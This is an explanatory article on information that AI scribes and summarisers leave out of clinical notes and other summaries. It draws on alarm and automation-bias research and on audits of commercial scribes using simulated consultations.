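# Omitted information in AI-generated summaries that decision-makers rely on

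## What counts as an omission in an AI summary

An AI summary is a short text that a language model produces from a longer source, such as a document or conversation. Language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Software companies now sell these models for writing up consultations, condensing hospital charts, taking minutes and shortening email threads. Doctors, caseworkers and managers increasingly act on the summaries without going back to the source.

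An *omission* is information that the source contains and that matters for the reader's purpose, but that the summary does not convey. A summary can also mislead its reader through *commission*, which is content that the model invented, altered or got wrong. Invented statements are usually called *hallucinations*.

### From sound to signed note

Medicine has the best-documented example of how such a summary is produced. An *ambient scribe* records a clinical encounter, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the note. Doctors using older dictation software decided what to include as they dictated, whereas doctors using a scribe decide what belongs in the note only after the model has drafted it.

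*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains this process to clinicians stage by stage. After the audio is recorded, each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so information lost early stays lost unless the model happens to fill it in correctly.

The microphone of a phone, tablet or laptop picks up only sound, so a recording of a doctor's visit misses anything silent. If a patient points to her hip and says "here," the recording doesn't capture where it hurts. It also misses a swelling that the doctor feels but doesn't mention, and any reasoning he keeps to himself. Noise and overlapping voices obscure some of what people say. Kuhn therefore advises clinicians to state their findings and reasoning aloud during the visit.

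Speech recognition software then produces a transcript by working out which words the signal most probably represents. Often more than one reading is plausible, especially when speech is fast, accented or full of clinical terms. Kuhn cites work on home-health visits in which transcription was worse for Black patients than for White patients, though that work tested speech recognition alone and not complete scribes. Tone of voice is also mostly lost. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the health system Kaiser Permanente, told HealthDay (2026) that how manic patients speak matters more than their words, and that his scribe struggles with such cues.

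The software must also work out who is speaking. If it labels the speaker incorrectly, it can lose a fact even when it keeps every word. For example, it can record a doctor's question ("any chest pain?") as the patient's complaint, or a mother's stroke as the patient's own.

The language model drafts the note from the transcript and instructions about the note's form. Most of the deliberate shortening happens at this step. The model may omit a symptom that came up once, or give a side issue more room than the main complaint. Rewording can also introduce errors. Dropping the word "probably" can turn a suspicion into a diagnosis, and a symptom that the patient denied can be recorded as one she has. If she gives the wrong dose of a drug and then corrects herself, the draft may keep the wrong dose.

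**Review and signature.** The clinician reads, edits and signs the draft, and is then responsible for its content. A missing line is harder to catch than a false one, as Kuhn points out, because nothing on the page marks the gap and fluent prose does not raise suspicion. Kuhn cites one simulated test of five products in which omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors. The clinician can also remove important information while editing, since scribe drafts tend to run long and need trimming.

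Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, lists handoffs between staff, billing codes, decisions about continuing care and the legal record among the things that depend on the signed note. One of her examples of a possible error is a warning symptom missing from the account of the illness. She presents this as a plausible, measurable failure and does not claim that anyone has yet shown how often it happens. Kuhn is similarly careful. Researchers have studied microphones, speech recognition and language models for much longer than they have studied finished scribes, so the list of possible losses is better supported than any estimate of their frequency.

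### An absence is a fault only for some purpose

Missing information counts against a summary only if the reader needed it. Fifteen minutes of ordinary talk comes to roughly 2,000 words, so a 150-word note of it is more than 90% shorter. The note should leave things out, because no one on a busy ward has time to read the full transcript.

*Salience* is how much a piece of source information deserves a place in the summary, given what the summary is for. *Coverage* is whether that information appears in the summary, in whole or in part. An omission is highly salient information that the summary doesn't cover. Anyone can check coverage by comparing the two texts, but assessing salience requires a judgement about what the reader is going to do, and two competent doctors may well judge differently.

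Take an invented consultation. A woman of 67 sees a doctor she has not met before about a painful knee. In ten minutes, eight facts come up:

- Her right knee has hurt for three weeks, and stairs make it worse.
- She did not fall or twist it.
- She takes ibuprofen from the pharmacy, 400 mg three times a day, and it helps a little.
- In 2019, while she was abroad, a similar painkiller gave her a bleeding stomach ulcer. A hospital there treated it, and her records at home do not mention it.
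- She lives on the third floor of a building without a lift.
- Her sister had a knee replaced last year and is delighted with it.
- The doctor thinks it is probably early osteoarthritis, but he isn't sure.
- He tells her to stop the ibuprofen and take paracetamol instead, up to 1 g four times a day.

The scribe produces this:

> Right knee pain for three weeks, worse on stairs.
> Taking ibuprofen with some relief.
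> Assessment: osteoarthritis of the right knee.
> Plan: paracetamol for pain.

The four-line note reads well. If its purpose is to inform the next doctor who prescribes for the patient, leaving out her sister's new knee is harmless. It would have been useful to include that she hadn't fallen, that her flat has no lift, and how much ibuprofen she takes. Without these details, the next doctor may have to ask again, or may order an X-ray to look for an injury she had already ruled out. Leaving out her ulcer is dangerous, because ibuprofen belongs to a class of drugs that can make ulcers bleed, and the note also omits the instruction to stop taking it. A doctor who reads the note learns that ibuprofen helps, will probably assume that the paracetamol is to be taken with it, and might reasonably prescribe a stronger drug of the same kind.

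How much each detail matters depends on who reads the summary. For a physiotherapist, the third-floor flat is among the most important details, and the dose of paracetamol hardly matters. An insurer who wants to know whether an accident caused the pain needs the one sentence about not falling. Even the sister's operation is somewhat relevant to a surgeon who is about to discuss a knee replacement with this patient and wants to know what she expects from it.

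Three of the eight facts appear in the note only in part. In a *partial omission*, the summary conveys part of a fact but drops a part that the reader needs. The standard case is a drug named without its dose, as with both painkillers here. Partial omissions are hard to classify because what remains can be false. Leaving "probably" out of the osteoarthritis diagnosis, for example, gives the reader an incorrect statement. One researcher will classify that as an omission and another as a commission, and both choices are defensible.

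Omissions are also hard to count. Four of the eight facts are completely absent from the four-line note, which gives an omission rate of 50%. Including the three partial omissions raises the rate to seven out of eight, or 88%. Counting only complete absences, but excluding the sister's knee as irrelevant, gives three out of seven, or 43%. None of these rates takes into account how much each fact matters, so omitting the ulcer counts the same as omitting the flat.

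Whether something counts as an omission also depends on what is treated as the source. Suppose that the doctor also felt fluid in the joint but didn't mention it. The scribe has omitted nothing if the source is the conversation, but the note lacks an examination finding if the source is the whole encounter. The gap can harm the patient under either definition. Researchers who compare notes with transcripts have an even narrower source, because the transcript lacks whatever the speech recogniser missed. Ekstrom's solution is to audit in stages, starting with the errors in the words, broken down by language and accent, then checking the speaker labels, and only then looking for clinical content that the note leaves out.

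### The signing clinician and the later reader

The harm that omitting the ulcer can do depends on who reads the note. The *signing clinician*, who was present at the encounter and approves the draft, can check it against memory. The doctor in the example heard about the ulcer and changed the treatment because of it, so he has a fair chance of noticing the omission if he reads the draft with any care. His chances are worse if he signs fifteen drafts at the end of the afternoon, and by the time the patient returns in six months, he may know little more than the note contains.

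A *later reader* is anyone who acts on the summary without having seen or heard the source, such as the night nurse, the specialist, the billing clerk or the caseworker deciding on a benefit. Later readers can notice a contradiction or an odd phrase, but the four lines about the knee contain neither. They could call the doctor or ask the patient, but a fluent note that omits the ulcer gives them no reason to. The recording is unlikely to help. According to Kuhn, vendors and health systems sometimes keep recordings and transcripts, but these may be stored outside the clinical record.

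Much therefore depends on the doctor who signs the note. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital group MedStar Health, told HealthDay that the United States has no federal safeguard for vetting scribe software. Abridge, the company behind Boyer's scribe, monitors its products after release through clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments. This is a sensible way to find errors that clinicians notice, but it is likely to miss the rest, because a doctor who doesn't notice that the note leaves out an ulcer won't correct it or complain.

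Some summaries have no signing clinician in this sense. When a language model condenses a patient's earlier notes for the nurse taking over the shift, that nurse may not have been present for any of the visits they describe. If a scribe produced some of those notes, the chart summary is a summary of summaries, and even the best model available could not restore the ulcer if the notes omitted it.

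### How widely people use such summaries

In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to a national survey between April and October 2025, weighted to represent the country. They found that 73% of hospitals used ambient documentation, 34% used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients, 33% used it to summarise charts for nursing handoffs, and 26% used it to summarise charts when a patient moves to another setting of care. The last two uses produce summaries for the people who take over the patient's care.

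These percentages count a hospital as using the tool even if only one department does, and the figures for individual doctors are much lower. Doximity, an online network for medical professionals, surveyed its own members and found that 29% of physicians used voice-based documentation tools such as scribes in the round ending in January 2026, up from 20% in spring 2025. It warns that its members may not represent the profession. The American Medical Association's 2026 survey of nearly 1,700 physicians found similar rates. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 28% for chart summaries. The 80% covers every professional use, including translation and reading up on research, so it doesn't measure how many physicians use AI for patient summaries.

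Office use is harder to measure. Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that Gallup found 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and 30% did so at least a few times a week. He gives no separate figure for summarising. The closest figure is from an earlier Gallup survey, in which 42% of employees who used AI at work had used it to consolidate information in the second quarter of 2025.

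KESQ's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* (2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 500 employed Americans. A third knew that an AI notetaker had been present at their meetings, and another 22% could not say whether anyone had recorded their meetings. The sample is small, and a law firm paid for the poll. In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced free summaries of long email threads, starting with American users in English. Gmail has 3 billion users worldwide, but it is not publicly known how many read the summary instead of the thread.

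Office workers can choose to skip a meeting and read the AI-generated notes instead. In a survey reported in Fortune's *Gen Zers are using AI to skip meetings, get promoted faster* (2025), 41% of those who did this said they had missed important context that the software had not picked up. The figure depends on what respondents remembered and were willing to admit. They could also report only the omissions they had discovered, such as when a colleague mentioned something or a deadline passed.

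## How a summary differs from an alarm filter

Software that selects what people see existed long before language models. An *alarm filter*, for example, passes some sensor signals on to the people monitoring them and suppresses the rest. Control rooms use these filters because one fault in a plant can trigger more alarms than its operators can read. Research on alarms and similar aids offers a well-developed theory of what happens when software omits something important. But summaries differ from alarm filters in ways that make a summary's omissions harder to find and count.

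### Hits, misses and thresholds

The theory starts from *signal detection*, which describes decisions about whether something is present. An alarm has four possible outcomes. When a real event happens, the alarm can sound (a *hit*) or stay silent (a *miss*). When nothing has happened, it can sound (a *false alarm*) or stay silent (a *correct rejection*).

Many alarms measure a quantity, such as heart rate, and sound when it passes a *threshold*. If a hospital lowers the threshold for a fast heart rate from 130 beats a minute to 110, its monitors will detect more patients in trouble but also sound for more patients who have just walked to the bathroom. Only a better detector can reduce both missed emergencies and false alarms at once. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) explain in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that the designer typically sets the threshold, and that the best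 setting depends on how common real events are and how much harm each kind of error does.

The person watching the alarm sees only whether it has sounded, so two other quantities matter more to her. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler define the *positive predictive value* as the probability that an event is real when the alarm sounds, and the *negative predictive value* as the probability that nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent. For a reader of a medical note, the nearest equivalent of the negative predictive value is the probability that a problem absent from the note did not come up in the consultation.

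A second theory concerns which parts of a job software takes over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can do more or less of each. An autopilot carries out actions, while an alarm filter works mostly on the first two stages, as does an ambient scribe, which selects statements from a transcript and combines them into an account of the illness.

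The doctor still chooses the treatment, and people often cite this as the safeguard. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, describes the clinician who reviews AI output as the "final filter" and warns that people are not always effective reviewers. Even an effective reviewer, who can reject a false statement in a note, can't take account of a stomach ulcer that the first two stages left out.

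### What people miss when the aid is silent

In automation research, an *operator omission error* is a person's failure to act because an automated aid gave no signal. "Omission" here refers to the person's inaction, not to missing text. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured these errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by giving people the same monitoring task with and without an aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes the experiment in detail.

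Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their attention was mostly on using a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If they did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

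The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives these rates as 41% and 3%. Skitka counted a miss only if the student didn't respond at all, so pressing the wrong button did not count. The aided students also followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, even though the instruments contradicted those instructions.

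The abstract of the 1999 paper says that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid helped them with the 88 routine events. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have recommended the aid and missed the errors that came with it. The same could happen with a summarising tool that improves most notes.

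When Skitka asked the students how often the aid had notified them of events, their average estimate was about 81%, below the true figure of 94%, so too much trust in the aid may not explain their behaviour. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire message, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

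Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that "complacency" is too simple an explanation. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. The software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases, and it could do harm even when readers distrusted it. They suggest several mechanisms, including that dismissing false prompts takes time, leaving less for searching the rest of the image, and that readers may start to require stronger signs of cancer in unmarked areas. These two mechanisms are conjectures, but telling people to be more careful would address neither.

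### Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is refraining from action when it doesn't. Operators make omission errors when they rely on an alarm that is silent when it should have sounded. In principle, compliance should depend only on the alarm's positive predictive value and reliance only on its negative predictive value, because each concerns a different kind of evidence. In practice, people don't fully separate the two.

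Dixon and colleagues gave 32 students a joystick task and a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge showed a failure in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. For a third group, the aid caught every failure but added 32 false alarms. For the fourth, it raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect, and after every trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether the participant had been right.

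When the miss-prone aid wrongly stayed silent, participants accepted the silence only 5% of the time, compared with 41% in Skitka's experiment. They watched the gauge themselves, which hurt their performance on the joystick task. The two experiments used different tasks, so the gap may have several causes, but a likely one is that Dixon's participants faced frequent misses, expected them and learned of their own errors within half a minute. Skitka's participants had only a general warning about an aid that was usually right, and her report mentions feedback only after the practice flights. A person reading a chart summary is in a position much closer to that of Skitka's participants.

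False alarms had a wider effect than the simple theory predicts. They slowed participants' responses to true alarms, and they also drew attention to the gauge while the aid was silent, so reliance fell as well. Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with 60 students who searched blurred images for a particular digit. A red cue meant the digit was present, and a green cue meant it was absent. Green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups compared here, but participants judged them partly by the accuracy of the red cues. They relied on green cues when 95% of the red cues were right, but showed no reliance when only 75% were.

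### Comparing the two

A filter's designer has to define the events it should detect, such as a heart rate above 130 for ten seconds, and two people who check the recording afterwards will agree on whether that happened. There is no equivalent list of the facts that a consultation note should include. The patient with the painful knee mentioned an ulcer that her doctor had no reason to expect, and another patient might mention a dead spouse, a planned flight or a neighbour's pills. Even experts disagree about which of these facts belong in the note.

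Someone also chose the 130 in the monitor's settings, and an engineer can try 120 on last month's recordings and count what changes. With a summary, the selection depends on the model's training, its instructions and the wording of the transcript, and no setting controls how important a fact must be to be included. A developer can ask for a longer note or a full list of medicines, but can't calculate how this will affect what the note says about the patient's medical history. Space in a short note is also limited, so a sentence about the stairs may take the place of one about the ulcer, whereas a simple filter checks each signal separately. Many systems choose words partly at random, so two runs on the same transcript can leave out different facts. A new version of the model can also change the selection without anyone intending it.

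An alarm filter that misses an event leaves out all of it, but a summary can also leave out part of a fact. Partial omissions may be harder to notice, because a reader who wonders about painkillers, for example, finds a line about them and stops looking.

An alarm filter can log every signal it suppresses, with the time, so a supervisor can review exactly what the operators didn't see. A summary usually comes without a list of what the model left out. The software can't simply print one, because a language model doesn't sort a transcript into accepted and rejected facts before it writes, so a person or another program has to go back to the source to produce the list. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, states that an automated system should inform its user when it fails or degrades. A scribe can report that its microphone has failed, but it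 has no comparable way to report that it omitted the ulcer.

Users also read alarm panels and summaries differently. Operators know that an alarm panel displays only alarms, so they take a dark panel to rule out only a limited set of dangers. A medical note is continuous prose with an assessment and a plan, so it reads like an account of the whole visit. A doctor who prescribes a stronger painkiller after reading the knee note also complies and relies in a single act, by acting on what the note contains and trusting that it would have mentioned ulcers if they mattered.

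### Both cases in numbers

Suppose a filter receives 10,000 signals in a month, passes on 1,000 and logs the 9,000 it suppresses. Staff examine a random sample of 900 suppressed signals and find no misses, meaning signals of real events. The other 8,100 may still contain some. If a proportion *p* of suppressed signals are misses, the chance that 900 random ones include none is (1 − *p*)⁹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.33%, or 3 in 900. This is the *rule of three*, a shortcut that puts the upper 95% limit on a failure rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* checks without a failure. For the 9,000 suppressed signals, the upper limit is about 30 misses.

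The filter probably missed at most 30 real events in its 9,000 silences, which would mean that at least 99.7% of the silences were right. But if real events are rare, the filter may still have missed a large share of them. If only 60 of the 1,000 alarms that reached the operators were real, the filter may have caught all 60 real events or only 60 out of 90, so its hit rate could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. The staff can narrow this range by examining more of the log.

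If a consultation has 30 facts that belong in the note, and a scribe keeps each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of a complete note is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The average note loses 1.5 facts. About 34% of notes lose exactly one, 26% lose two and 19% lose three or more. A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% coverage, although nearly four out of five notes would be incomplete. For 95% of notes to be complete, the scribe would have to keep each fact with a probability of about 99.8%.

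Losses are probably not independent. A wrong speaker label or a noisy stretch of recording can remove several related facts together. Suppose the 30 facts fall into six groups of five, and the scribe keeps or loses each group as a whole, again with a 0.95 chance of keeping it. The average loss is still 1.5 facts per note, but 74% of notes are now complete and the rest are missing 5.7 facts on average. A clinic that knows only the coverage rate can't tell whether to expect many small gaps or a few large ones.

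The 0.95 is also an average across facts. A model may be more likely to keep an ulcer than a remark about stairs because ulcers matter clinically, or less likely because the patient mentioned the ulcer only once, in passing. The count of 30 facts depends on who is judging. A second doctor might think 40 facts belong in the note, and would then expect the same scribe, at the same 95%, to produce a complete note only 13% of the time. The staff checking the alarm log had a similar problem with rare events, but they at least knew there were 9,000 signals to check.

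### How far the contrast holds

Real alarm systems are less clear-cut than the heart-rate example. Doctors disagree about what counts as the start of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, so they also disagree about when a sepsis alarm should sound. A clinic may learn only much later that a mammogram it passed as normal showed a cancer. Logs of suppressed signals help only if someone reads them.

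Some summaries resemble a filter in that they work partly from a closed list. A discharge form may have a fixed field for allergies, for example, and a reader can easily see when that field is empty. The reader loses this protection if the model writes "none reported" because the transcript didn't mention allergies. The form also doesn't protect against the omission of facts it has no field for.

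The source often remains available, as when a nurse can open the full chart or a manager can scroll through the email thread, and this seems to weaken the contrast further. But Skitka's experiment shows that access to an accurate source is not enough on its own to keep people from missing things. The accurate gauges were on the screen the whole time, and the aided students still missed two in five of the unannounced events. Checking a summary against its source also takes longer than glancing at a gauge, and can take most of the time the summary was meant to save. On the other hand, the students had ten seconds to notice a gauge while managing a joystick, and a doctor who doubts a note can usually stop and look. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often readers of summaries would check the source.

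The signing clinician is an exception because she can check the draft against her own memory, but that memory is fallible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights with automation failures and found that the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A doctor who always asks about allergies might similarly be sure that she asked this time, even if she didn't. Using a scribe could also weaken her memory. People retain information better when they produce it than when they read it, and AHRQ suggests, without giving a measurement, that clinicians who no longer write their own notes may recall less about their patients.

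### What to expect of readers and checkers

If the older findings carry over, later readers will tend to assume that a patient doesn't have a problem that the summary doesn't mention. They are also likely to get worse at noticing omissions as summaries improve. For example, if a tool leaves out something important in 10 of every 100 notes and wary readers catch half of these, five get through. If a better version leaves out something important in only 4 notes and its less wary readers catch one, three get through. Patients are safer than before, but readers now miss three quarters of the omissions instead of half.

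Fewer hallucinations may have a similar effect. Participants in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues judged the all-clear by the accuracy of the alarms, and readers may likewise judge a summary's completeness by the accuracy of what it includes. If so, a developer who removes invented statements without reducing omissions could make readers less inclined to open the source. The alarm experiments cannot show whether this happens, because none of them used prose, but researchers could test it directly by introducing both invented statements and omissions into the same set of summaries.

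General warnings will probably do little. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced how often they followed false instructions but not how often they missed unannounced events. Two-person crews missed such events as often as people working alone, so a second reader of the same summary may not add much protection either. The pilots who felt accountable for their use of the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues could not produce this effect by imposing accountability. A specific warning is more likely to help, because Dixon's participants coped well with misses when they knew to expect them. A nurse who reads that a chart summary covers only the past two years knows to check older records, which she would not learn from a general notice that AI can make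 mistakes. How well readers notice gaps in prose also depends on the psychology of missing information, which alarm research hardly covers.

An automated checker needs the source, because the summary alone can reveal an empty field or a contradiction but not a missing ulcer. It also needs a standard for what matters, and where experts disagree about that, its measured accuracy will depend on whose list the researchers use. Comparing two summaries of the same conversation takes less work, but it finds only omissions that differ between them. If omissions were independent, the second summary would contain 95% of the facts missing from the first, but if the model drops the ulcer every time, the comparison will not reveal it. Any checker that flags possible omissions produces alarms again, so someone has to choose its threshold, and users will come to rely on the absence of an alarm too.

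## Audits of AI scribes on simulated consultations

Researchers can count what a scribe leaves out only if they know what the doctor and patient said. Simulated consultations make this easy. Researchers read a script aloud or play a recording to one or more scribes, then compare the draft notes with the original words. Because no real patient takes part, they can test competing products on identical consultations and deliberately include difficult details. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, for example, 16 specialists at the US Veterans Health Administration saw actors playing patients while two scribes recorded at once. Some scenes included a translator, a relative or noisy interruptions.

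Simulated consultations tend to be shorter and tidier than real ones, so these audits probably overstate how well the scribes perform. Reviewers also judge the draft before a clinician reviews and signs it, so the audits show which omissions the clinician would have to catch but not which would remain in the final record.

### Counting errors by memory and by checklist

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial products with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's while the scribe listened. Two residents read each script for each product, which gave 44 draft notes. The residents marked errors in the drafts, and two reviewers sorted the errors into four types: omissions, additions, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text.

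The residents found 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per note, and 31 of the 44 notes (70%) had at least one. Omissions made up 55 of the first product's 66 errors (83%), or 2.5 per note, and 33 of the second's 61 (54%), or 1.5 per note. One note omitted which ear the physical examination findings referred to.

Biro and Kuhn both suggest that omissions are harder to spot than false statements, because clinicians have to recall the visit to notice them. The residents who audited the notes may have missed some omissions for the same reason. They had read the script aloud, but Biro describes no checklist of facts that each note should contain.

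Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) used checklists to test five products, four commercial and one free, in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, the study Kuhn cites. For each of 14 simulated visits, two clinical experts had listed the key facts, such as symptoms, medicines, examination findings and parts of the plan. The researchers played recordings of the visits, which averaged 13 minutes, to a phone about a foot away in a quiet room.

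On average, 26.3% of the listed facts were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The free product had the highest error rate, at 46% of the facts, and wrote by far the shortest notes. Two clinicians judged that an average of three errors per visit could have caused moderate to severe harm. They rated 13 errors as potentially causing severe harm or death, and nine of these involved omissions. For example, two products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

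Anderson and colleagues also checked the transcripts that four of the products generated. These had an average of 13.9 errors per visit, but only about a fifth of those errors, fewer than three per visit, reached the note. The average note had well over ten errors, so most of the losses seem to have happened when the language model wrote the note. Better speech recognition alone would not have prevented them.

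The products also missed different facts. All five reported 36% of the facts correctly, and none reported another 4% correctly. The remaining 60% were correct in some notes but not in others. A clinic that ran two products on the same visit could therefore find many omissions by comparing the notes, although someone would still have to decide which differences mattered.

Anderson and colleagues took their recordings and checklists from earlier work at the same university. That work, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), tested notes that a general-purpose chatbot wrote from transcripts. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a later audit that also compares the earlier ones, gives the result as 23.6 errors per case, 86.3% of them omissions. The chatbot was also inconsistent. When it wrote three notes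 for the same visit, only 53% of the facts were correct in all three. Anderson and colleagues found 16.4 errors per case, which suggests some improvement, especially as their scribes had to work from audio rather than transcripts.

None of these three audits compared the AI scribes' notes with human notes written from the same recordings and marked in the same way. The audits show that AI scribes omit a lot, but not whether a busy doctor would omit less.

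### Ontario's tests of 20 vendors

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes before the government approved them for doctors to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the tests. Each vendor received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and sent back the notes its software produced. Medical professionals then checked whether the notes were accurate and complete.

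Of the 20 vendors that Supply Ontario approved, 17 produced notes that missed key details about the patients' mental health in at least one of the two tests. Six produced notes that missed these details wholly or partly in both. Notes from 12 vendors named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and notes from nine contained made-up information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.

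The figure of 17 out of 20 counts vendors, so it doesn't mean that 85% of details were omitted. A product that lost one detail from one recording counts the same as a product that lost everything from both. Two recordings are also too few to estimate how often any product fails. The results do show that the problem was common among products on sale, and it may have been worse than the audit found, because the vendors produced the notes on their own premises. They had to attest that they hadn't edited the notes, but the Auditor General points out that they could have processed each recording several times.

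These errors had little effect on which vendors were approved because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 available points, while a presence in Ontario was worth up to 159. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, and a vendor could have scored zero and still been approved. Supply Ontario has since agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems, but it rejected the recommendation to give accuracy more weight.

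The Auditor General doesn't mention any human-written notes of the two recordings. Doctors may also leave out mental-health details, because they are rushed or because a patient would rather not have them on file.

### Comparisons with human note-takers

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. The humans were clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes from 1 to 5 on ten qualities without knowing who or what had written them.

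The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest difference was for a patient with acute low back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). Across the five cases, the AI notes scored lower on all ten qualities, and the biggest gap was in thoroughness, at 1.23 points.

The scribes' lower thoroughness ratings are consistent with more omissions, but the raters gave an overall impression and did not count missing facts. Fox and colleagues also cite a study of 220 emergency notes in which two ratings of the same note on this scale barely correlated (*r* = 0.07). Random disagreement between raters is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one, so it is unlikely to explain why people did better in every case. A more serious concern is that the clinicians were writing for a study. They might write less thorough notes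 at the end of a full day, when many of them would use a scribe.

Quality scores can also fail to match omission counts. Anderson and colleagues used a version of the same scale, with a maximum of 45, alongside their checklists. The product with the fewest errors, at 17% of the facts, scored 35.0, while another with errors in 22% of the facts scored highest, at 39.4. A well-organised note can impress a reader who doesn't have the checklist, even if it lacks an important fact.

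*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) had a similar result. The study ran six scribes on four recordings from a Canadian medical examination and rated every product's notes as good to excellent, although omissions were among the common errors. Because the answer key included physicians' notes, the study couldn't test how complete those notes were. *Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies that compared AI notes with clinicians' notes, but none that used an established validation framework. Such comparisons can mislead because clinicians' reference notes also have gaps.

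Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. Reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note. Human notes contain faults too, but this result concerns invented content rather than omissions. None of the audits described so far uses the same method to count omissions in human and AI notes of the same consultations.

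### A census of 565 notes

The largest of these audits dates from August 2026. Its four authors work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems. One of their main conclusions is that buyers should ask how vendors measure errors, which suits the company's business. They say they used none of Composo's products in the measurements, and they have published their prompts, the models' verdicts and the evidence from the transcripts.

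Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Of these, 57 were recorded British primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, including 30 with details that scribes tend to get wrong. The scribes produced 565 notes in total, with scribe A writing two notes, in different formats, for each consultation it received.

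Language models did most of the reviewing, in two stages:

- **Discovery.** Claude Opus 5, a model from the company Anthropic, searched every note 12 times. Eleven searches each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and the twelfth looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors, of which the model rated 5,898 as important enough to keep.
- **Verification.** Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute every remaining candidate. A third model settled disagreements. Only 618 candidates survived.

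Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified error. The scribes had no patient records, and some invented names, sexes and dates that a clinic's system might have supplied. Excluding those errors lowers the rate to 24.8%.

Omissions made up 143 of the 618 findings (23.1%) and affected 15.4% of the notes. Wrong output accounted for 33.5% of findings and additions for 29.3%. In one omission, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and nothing about allergies. In another, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice but left out the diagnosis. Scribe A dropped diagnoses in this way in 22 consultations and in both note formats, while neither of the other two scribes had any errors in this cluster. This looks like a design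 fault that the vendor could fix.

Two searches could report the same error, and Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. This double counting doesn't affect the percentage of notes with errors.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. These checks suggest that few findings were false, but they can't reveal errors that all 12 searches missed.

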